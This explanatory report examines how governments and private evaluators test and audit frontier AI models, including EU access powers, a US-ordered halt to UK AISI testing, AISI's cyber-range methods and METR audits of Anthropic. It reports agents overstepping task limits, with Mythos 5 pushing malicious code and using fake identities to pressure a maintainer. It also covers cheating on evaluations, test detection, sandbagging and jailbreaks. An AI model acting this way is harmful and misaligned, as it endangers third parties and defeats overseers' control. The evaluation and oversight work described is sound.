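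**European law** is the only one of these routes that can override a developer's refusal. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested don't settle whether the developer is obeying the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the most capable models may pose across the EU. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It must give reasons and set a deadline, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply. Before requesting access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards.

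Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so private evaluators can gain access to a model without the developer's consent. The experts must be independent of every AI developer, which may rule out some of the specialist firms that work for developers. The Act leaves the procedure for choosing the experts to implementing rules.

The article does not provide for routine testing before each release, so private evaluators have to rely on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Developers that sign the code promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to versions without safeguards where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues point out that there is no agreement on what counts as sufficient.

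ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, negotiated for months before Anthropic gave it access to Mythos 5 in September 2026. ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, a Commission spokesperson told MLex, but it did not get Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA's experience is weak evidence about Article 92 of the AI Act, because ENISA doesn't enforce the Act and the Commission's enforcement powers were only weeks old.

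Most private evaluators still depend on a contract with the developer, which sets out what model they see, for how long and with what level of access. Hurel and colleagues cite research that found some companies fairly open, while others gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted security researchers more permissive models, but only for cybersecurity work.

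### The suspension of AISI's access in autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the first Mythos model, without first showing it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1. OpenAI was still cooperating with AISI. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release just a week earlier.

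On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises the Politico story, which traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

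Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to be complying. The company declined to comment, but its launch announcement had said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to add international partners. OpenAI also declined to comment, leaving it unclear whether the company had withheld anything. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test either company's new models.

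*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the White House had reversed its position, so American developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that the reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan.

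That was 17 days after the Politico report. Both dates come from newspaper stories, so the restriction itself may have lasted longer. The news that AISI could have early access again came 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1.

The official's claim of a settled policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's recent access to models. A few weeks earlier, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and in June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Both cases are consistent with the policy only if American officials had finished with those models first.

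On 12 June the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (discussed in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). ITPro reported that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access to get the controls lifted. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. American testing may be voluntary on paper, but a company that has recently faced such an order will think hard before declining.

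AISI could test Opus 5.5 only after its launch, as any customer could, without Anthropic's help and too late for Anthropic to fix a fault before the public had the model. It could not test Mythos 5.1 even after launch, because Anthropic had restricted that model to approved partners.

### How far goodwill can carry testing

Until September, the obvious weakness of voluntary testing was that a developer might refuse. The suspension showed that even a willing developer has to answer to its own government, and AISI's agreements with American companies cannot bind the White House.

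The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex responded that an institute which relies on developers to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law requiring testing would help when a developer is reluctant. In September, though, it would have left Anthropic with opposite instructions from two governments, and the US government had already shown it could cut off the company's foreign business. Anthropic might well have kept the model out of Britain.

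Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute was more pessimistic. He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and he called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". His forecast looked more plausible in September than it did after the reversal. But a minister had to lobby to get the access back, and the White House has made no public commitment to maintain it.

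There is still a good case for keeping access voluntary. A law can oblige a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to make the company's engineers help outsiders get the best performance out of it. A legal duty would also have to define how much access is enough, which the field has failed to do, and a hostile developer could supply only the minimum. An institute with no power to punish may hear about problems sooner, since a company risks less by admitting them.

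The results have also been good. AISI had access to Anthropic's first Mythos model in April and tested Mythos 5 before its June launch, while ENISA did not get access to Mythos 5 until September. Because Britain is a modest market, developers could respond to a testing requirement by releasing their models there late.

Voluntary access lets a developer withhold the model that worries it most. It may also make testers reluctant to criticise developers. In August AISI reported that OpenAI and Anthropic agents had taken unauthorised actions in its laboratory, and weeks later Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The White House's wishes are a much more likely explanation than resentment, and OpenAI, which AISI had also criticised, continued to share its models. But developers don't have to explain a refusal, so outsiders can only guess at the reason.

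A reserve power might keep most of the benefits. Testing would continue by agreement, and the government could demand access only when a developer refused, much as the Commission can talk to a company before invoking Article 92. Britain would also need an understanding with the US government on how long American officials may hold a model before AISI gets access, to avoid a repeat of what happened in September.

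## How a government institute tests a model for security risks

A security test follows much the same order whoever runs it. The testers choose a threat, build tasks that stand in for it, get the model to perform as well as it can, compare the result with a baseline, attack the safeguards, then grade and report. A government institute has its biggest advantages over a private evaluator at the start and end. A good recent example is the test AISI published on 1 December 2026, which ran two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network.

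### From a threat to a task

Testers begin with a risk model, which describes who might attack, which steps are hard for them today and which of those an AI model could make easier. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to match its tests to the attacker. If the expected attacker is a novice, the prompts should read like a novice's, and testers can copy them from recorded conversations with novices. The tests also have to cover the whole risk model. AISI found in its first year that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

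Threat intelligence matters most at this stage. AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps defend British organisations, when designing its newest cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. A firm like Irregular may employ equally good hackers, but it doesn't normally see what the intelligence services know about hostile states. Tests for biological weapons risks need staff with security clearance for the same reason.

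In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers left no deliberate way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A model that finds a planted flaw may only be good at puzzles designed to be solved. To get into Zero Energy, a model had to find a weakness that the designers had missed, even though the design had been through a security review (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

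Testers cannot test biological risk as directly, because the full task would be dangerous. They use proxies, such as harmless laboratory problems that require similar skills, and ask specialists whether success on the proxy would carry over to the real task. Some proxies involve tools instead of organisms. For example, in October 2026 AISI published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If agents can do this, restricting access to the original tools offers less protection.

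AISI has four main kinds of test, and they differ a good deal in cost:

- **Automated questions** cover many topics cheaply but don't resemble real use.
- **Agent tasks** give the model tools and a goal that takes many steps.
- **Expert red teaming** has specialists probe the model, usually trying each scenario only once.
- **Human uplift studies** compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

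In 2024 AISI was piloting three tiers of testing. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. Worrying results would lead to another one to two weeks of more manual work and then, if the concern remained, to several weeks of full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study. This saves time before a release, but if the automated tests miss a capability, the institute does not go on to the later tiers, which AISI listed as an open scientific problem.

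The institute also writes down its methods and drafts its report before it receives the model. Only details that depend on the model, such as the final prompts, are left until later. This is mainly for speed and quality control, but it also makes it harder to drop a test for giving an awkward result.

### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation means finding out how well a model can do with help. Testers switch off or get round its safeguards, improve the instructions, adjust settings and sometimes fine-tune it. They also build scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it recover from errors. They have to do this on different tasks from the ones they score, because tailoring the help to the scored tasks would lead them to overestimate the model's ability.

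Test results also depend on how much computing the agent may use. In early 2026, AISI and Irregular jointly found that recent models succeeded at more cyber tasks when testers gave them larger computing budgets. AISI later found that raising the usual limits also changed how fast the most advanced models appeared to be improving.

An institute adds less at this step than at any other. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), so a private firm could easily afford a run. The institute's main advantage is that developers trust it with model versions that lack their cyber safeguards, but a developer could also trust a private evaluator with them.

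### Baselines, and how far open models lag

GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network in all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The baseline, an older model called GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Sol's failures make it unlikely that just any modern model could take over the network, but they don't show how a team of human hackers would have done.

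Testers need a human baseline to compare a model's results against. They have to decide whether to recruit experts or novices, how long to give them, whether to let them use the internet and how to make sure they try. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared models' results in chemistry, biology and hacking with those of human experts. AISI can also compare rival companies' models, because it has tested many of them. A private evaluator could build a similar record only if enough developers agreed to work with it.

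AISI compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with leading closed models. In July 2026 it reported that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In a joint evaluation that month, AISI and CAISSI found that another open model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American closed models on hacking.

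The gap between closed and open models roughly shows how long defenders have to prepare. A company can restrict or withdraw a closed model, but once people have downloaded an open model's weights, they can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. GPT-6 Astra came out around the start of September 2026. If a gap of four to seven months holds, an open model with similar hacking skills should appear between January and April 2027. The gap might be wider on a problem as hard as Zero Energy, though it has been narrowing.

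### Safeguards, grades and reports

Testers also examine the model with its safeguards on, because most people will use that version. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and that every model was vulnerable. If each of those behaviours came from a separate attempt, about 3.4 percent of attempts worked. A safeguard that stops 97 attempts in 100 will frustrate a casual user but may not stop someone who can automate the attack. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique for attacking the best-defended systems. It produces universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests.

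Private testers are just as good at finding jailbreaks, but an institute's specialists may be better at judging the answers a jailbreak produces. Someone who knows which details a weapons programme would lack can tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous.

Grading is easy when the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, since it either gets the data or doesn't. For written answers, AISI often has another model do the marking using criteria from specialists, and checks that model's marks against human ones. The institute also needs to know how close a failed attempt came to succeeding, so partial credit helps when a model completes, say, nine steps of a ten-step attack.

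AISI can then send the result to more places than a private evaluator can. Its findings go to AI companies, national security partners and other governments, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The institute can therefore publish a general conclusion and give the sensitive detail to officials with the right clearance, although outsiders can't check the detail it withholds. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience after Zero Energy. A private firm can publish the same finding, but it will rarely get a national security agency to act on it so quickly.

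AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not mean that anyone with an OpenAI account can break into a company. Thesis9 notes that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is strong evidence that the model can find its own way through a well-designed network, but much weaker evidence about what would happen once a defender noticed.

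### The July 2026 incident

To find out the most a model can do, testers remove its safeguards, give it powerful tools and set it a hard goal. Each step also makes the test more dangerous. In December 2025 the British government announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, but that stopped being true the following summer.

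Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

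| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the task | Separate actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

AISI found no real-world harm from the actions, although some had limited real-world effects. It admits that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on alert people, with no technical barrier that would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

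On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. The alert came from general network monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring of the agents while they worked.

AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within its limits. The institute also hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, because it assumed that models with safety training didn't need to be told. It concedes that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider. These mistakes don't fully explain what happened, since agents sometimes went outside the task's limits even when they had all the instructions they needed to solve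 it properly.

The incident seems unlikely to have been a stunt to show off the developers' products, a possibility some commentators raised, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI discovered and disclosed the behaviour, and the disclosure embarrassed AISI as well as the two companies.

AISI reported the activity to GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. It also paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most testing could resume after three changes, made with help from the NCSC:

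- **Internet controls.** Testers now have to justify internet access each time, and finer controls limit what an agent can reach.
- **Live monitoring.** New monitoring watches each test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- **Redesigned evaluations.** Designers assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could do if it does, and check that the task has a legitimate solution.

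The pause lasted about two months, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during it. AISI tested that model before release but presumably had to leave out the most dangerous cyber tests. Carrying on with the same setup would have been worse, but an institute with better containment would not have needed to pause.

### What the October investigation found

AISI spent the autumn studying the model's behaviour as well as its own security. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a closed simulation. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems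 were most prominent in Mythos 5.

This weakens the most comforting explanation, that the model thought it was playing a game. In its post on the investigation, AISI (2026) counts alignment failures (a model's failure to act as intended and respect its limits) among the causes of the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, also examined what the conduct revealed about the model's alignment.

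Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. The difference matters when deciding whether to release a model, because one that behaves well only when it detects a test could behave badly with customers. There is also no general trend towards better behaviour. In September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

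### Containment for public and private evaluators

Private evaluators have had similar failures. One outside evaluation partner built all four tests in which Claude models reached the open internet by mistake, and each time Claude gained unauthorised access to somebody else's real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed the fourth, which happened in January but was discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

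AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection and Anthropic's partner had opened one by accident, but in both cases nobody was watching the agent closely enough to stop it at the time. Containment rules should therefore depend on how dangerous the test is, regardless of whether a government or a private firm runs it. A small firm testing a model without safeguards needs the same barriers as AISI, even though it cannot call on the NCSC.

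*Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government issued in November 2026, advises companies and public bodies that test AI models' cyber skills to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools. It also advises them to give the agent few permissions and passwords that expire quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying on instructions to the model, or on the model's own safeguards, to keep a test under control.

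AISI probably should have told its agents not to contact real people, but that instruction might not have stopped Mythos 5. In the October replays, the model often attacked even when it said, on being asked, that real people would be harmed. Before handing over a model without safeguards, a developer should ask for proof that the test network can reach the internet only where someone has approved it, and that a person or program can stop a run within minutes. The developer should also require the evaluator to keep full records and to tell affected people promptly if anything gets out of the test network. Developers should meet the same conditions when they run such tests themselves.

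Strict containment cuts the model off from the internet, which a real attacker would have, so the test may underestimate what the model can do. Evaluators can recover much of the realism by putting tools and copies of useful websites inside the closed network, though this takes work and the copies go out of date.

### Spotting a weak result

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a claim about safety is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), completing a task sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but failing a task does not set an upper bound.

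The number of attempts is the simplest thing to check. A model that breaks into a network in one of every ten attempts on average still has a 28 percent chance of failing 12 times in a row. Testers can also miss rare misbehaviour. Mythos 5 went outside its task in 9 of 43 runs, so a tester who stopped after five runs would have had roughly a 31 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. That figure assumes that the runs were independent, but they weren't entirely, because one agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used. The containment failure therefore also made part of the measurement less reliable.

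Testers can repeat a task with larger budgets to see whether a model had enough time or computing power. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, they have measured only the minimum the model can do. Testers can also miss capabilities when the testing window is short. An institute that gets a model one week before release can run automated questions and some agent tasks, but not a study of human uplift, and its report should make that clear.

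Cheating can also inflate a model's score. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. An agent that finds the answer through a flaw in the test may look like a skilled hacker without doing the work the test was meant to measure. The best way to catch this is to read the record of the agent's actions, and AISI has released software called Transect that helps people follow long records.

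It is harder to deal with a model that recognises it is being tested. In April an agent inside one of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) closed environments identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite attempts to prevent this. Testers can remove such clues, compare more and less realistic versions of the same scenario, and search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but they may still miss a model that notices the test and doesn't mention it. AISI has also experimented with ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

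Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good behaviour is less trustworthy when the model has noticed the test, because the model may behave differently with real users.

A test can also become too easy. Zero Energy was AISI's hardest range, and GPT-6.2 Astra beat it every time, so AISI can no longer use it to tell whether the next model is better. AISI needed a harder network within eight months of the first model completing its April range, and it now needs another.

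## How a private evaluator or auditor examines a developer

AISI's Zero Energy test measured what GPT-6.2 Astra can do with its cyber safeguards switched off. An insurer covering OpenAI would also want to know who inside the company can use that version. That can't be learned by testing the model further, so somebody has to read the company's records and question its staff. Private evaluators have begun to do this. METR, for example, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

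### What a model test can miss

Brundage and colleagues call the main danger an "abstraction error", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a whole company from accurate findings about one part of it. The developer in the earlier example promised to block requests for attack code and to let only a few employees use the model without safeguards. An auditor could test its public model and find it well controlled, while a preview version for business partners has weaker filters. The developer could also loosen a filter the week after the test, changing how the product behaves without changing the model.

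A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still fulfil it in pieces across several chats, or when other software chains its actions together. Conversely, strong controls can keep a dangerous model fairly safe. A developer may defend its public service well but leave the model's weights on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could take them and run the model without the filters that the auditor tested.

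*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes examining the developer's models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware is relevant to safety because a company that cannot account for its computing power may have trained a model without telling the auditor.

The paper defines a frontier AI audit as a check of a developer's claims and practices that requires deep, secure access to non-public information. Research based only on published documents therefore doesn't qualify. The definition covers companies that keep their model weights private and whose models are no more than a year behind the best.

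Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting critical files; failures of information security; and "emergent social phenomena", which include emotional dependence on chatbots and help with self-harm. They checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, and found that it covered everything except incidents that involved no frontier system or did little harm. They leave out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

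### From a claim to an opinion

An auditor needs a specific claim to check, and a developer's statement that its model is "safe" is too vague. Anthropic published a more useful claim in a February 2026 risk report, a document in which the company argues that its models' risks are acceptable. Anthropic said there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. A model able to do researchers' work could rapidly speed up dangerous science, or AI development itself.

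METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* breaks Anthropic's argument into five claims. For each claim, the reviewers rated the reasoning and how clearly Anthropic had presented its evidence, and said whether they agreed. They defined a "significant" issue as one that creates real uncertainty without changing the report's main conclusion, and a "critical" issue as one that would make them significantly disagree with that conclusion.

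The reviewers had to write these criteria themselves. Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI has no accepted set of criteria that is detailed enough, so auditors have to draw on regulations, industry practice and the developer's own promises. They suggest that auditors record their questions, measures and standards for success before seeing results, as scientists do when they preregister a study. Developers may also want different things from an assessment. In *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, lists confirming a developer's claims, adding an independent method and supplying extra expertise as possible aims.

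On 6 March Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public supplement to its report. The supplement contained an internal review, some results from monitoring for faster AI research, and the questions from a staff survey. The team could discuss these with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It also used material from an earlier review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

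A mutual nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic redact sensitive information from the review, but it redacted nothing. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also veto publication. METR was free to say publicly that the review was under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed a veto. METR wants to drop general vetoes in future.

Auditors need to keep some information from developers, so Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's test questions without consent. They also suggest that auditors treat an unjustified refusal of access as evidence against the developer, as financial auditors do with missing records.

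**Gathering and testing the evidence** mostly meant examining a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Many of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on these employees' opinions. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

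METR found that five of the 16 employees had at first given different answers. Anthropic had asked those five to clarify what they meant, but hadn't questioned the employees whose answers implied low risk. One of the five never directly answered that the model fell short, so the accurate count was 15 employees who said it did and one missing answer.

The wording of the survey was a bigger problem. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%". Someone who put the chance at 1 percent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45 percent, so 15 such answers cannot establish that a risk is very low. The survey also told staff that Anthropic would use it to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

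The reviewers also disputed the logic. A model that cannot fully automate research might run all the experiments while people choose the direction, and that could still speed up AI progress enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. A reader who saw only that METR agreed would not know that it found Anthropic's case inadequate and would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

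**Correcting the facts** took about a month. The reviewers sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April, 52 days after the review began, they sent two finished versions, one assessing the report as it stood and one assuming Anthropic would make the corrections it had promised. The first version lists the miscounted answer as a significant issue, and the second omits it. METR (2026) published both in May and recommended the original.

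A developer should be able to correct an auditor's mistakes, but the same conversation gives it a chance to persuade the auditor to drop criticism, and readers who see only the final version can't tell which happened. Publishing both versions addresses this problem. In a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) likewise published separate assessments of the 11 February and 3 March drafts. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a procedure in which the developer responds at fixed points, the auditor documents its objections, and an arbitrator settles any remaining disputes.

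**The opinion** should state its scope, exclusions, level of assurance, reasoning and recommendations. The April review covered a single threat and excluded the sections on chemical and biological weapons. Its conclusion did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI had already seen take over a simulated company network by the time the review came out.

Auditors therefore have to repeat their work. Brundage and colleagues would match the timing to how fast things change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor filters and settings continuously for changes. Auditors would list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse when one of them changed. When the paper appeared, nearly all outside assessments were one-off.

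### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more access in its next big engagement, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October (roughly 28 person-weeks). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic paid METR no fee but gave it free use of its models.

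The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They based much of this estimate on an index that combines benchmark results, on which Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. That figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and fell to 1.4 when the evaluators included other developers' models. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

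The benchmark figure is very sensitive to the method, so the other evidence matters a great deal, but the public can't see most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say which of them depended on redacted material, and include a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

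The stated reason is plausible, because rivals could learn from details of how Anthropic speeds up its research. But outsiders have to trust METR on a conclusion that METR considers very uncertain, and the news coverage left out much of that uncertainty. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omits the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

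The access was most clearly useful in a companion review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

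METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public version of Anthropic's statement was defensible, but it gave readers the wrong impression of how close the company was to that threshold, and only someone who had also seen the non-public version could have pointed this out.

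*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) also examined the August report, but with far less access. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither. All three publications are METR reviews of Anthropic, but a buyer who assumed they were equally thorough would be badly misled.

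### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit supports. The level describes the depth of the audit and does not measure how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor can detect | What may escape |
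|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, written reasoning, filters that can be switched off, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, safety documents, samples of logs, records of computing use, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; broken promises in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret systems; sophisticated fraud |
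| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, any record or member of staff, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspection, unannounced visits by several teams | Active deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

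At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the developer says without checking it. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for instance by rerunning a sample of the developer's tests and confirming that the model under audit is the one customers use. At AAL-3, the auditor may look anywhere, and someone other than the developer has to pay for the audit. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant to convince even a party that expects cheating, such as the United States or China checking whether the other is keeping to an agreement between them.

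The paper roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a company that trains frontier models. Money is probably easier to find than qualified people or a developer willing to open its files.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for every frontier developer and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading ones. It counts METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's autumn 2026 work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 in its length and its use of interviews and internal data, but it addressed a single question and did not examine most of the company's safety practices.

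METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered more companies, assessing the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside their developers' control. Apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. No single developer can compare four developers in the same month by itself, though this too was a pilot on one kind of risk.

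According to the paper, no frontier developer had undergone a full audit, as the paper defines it, by the end of 2025. There is still no public record of such an audit by a big accountancy firm or by AVERI, which designs audits but does not conduct them. Schellman's certification of Anthropic involved an outside audit, but of the company's management system.

The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are further off. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult to achieve and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. Three problems stand in the way.

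An auditor has to know that it has seen everything important, but an employee can carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and a developer can switch off a safety feature in a moment. Rewards for whistleblowers might expose some of these acts. Strict accounting for computing power would at least limit the size of any hidden model.

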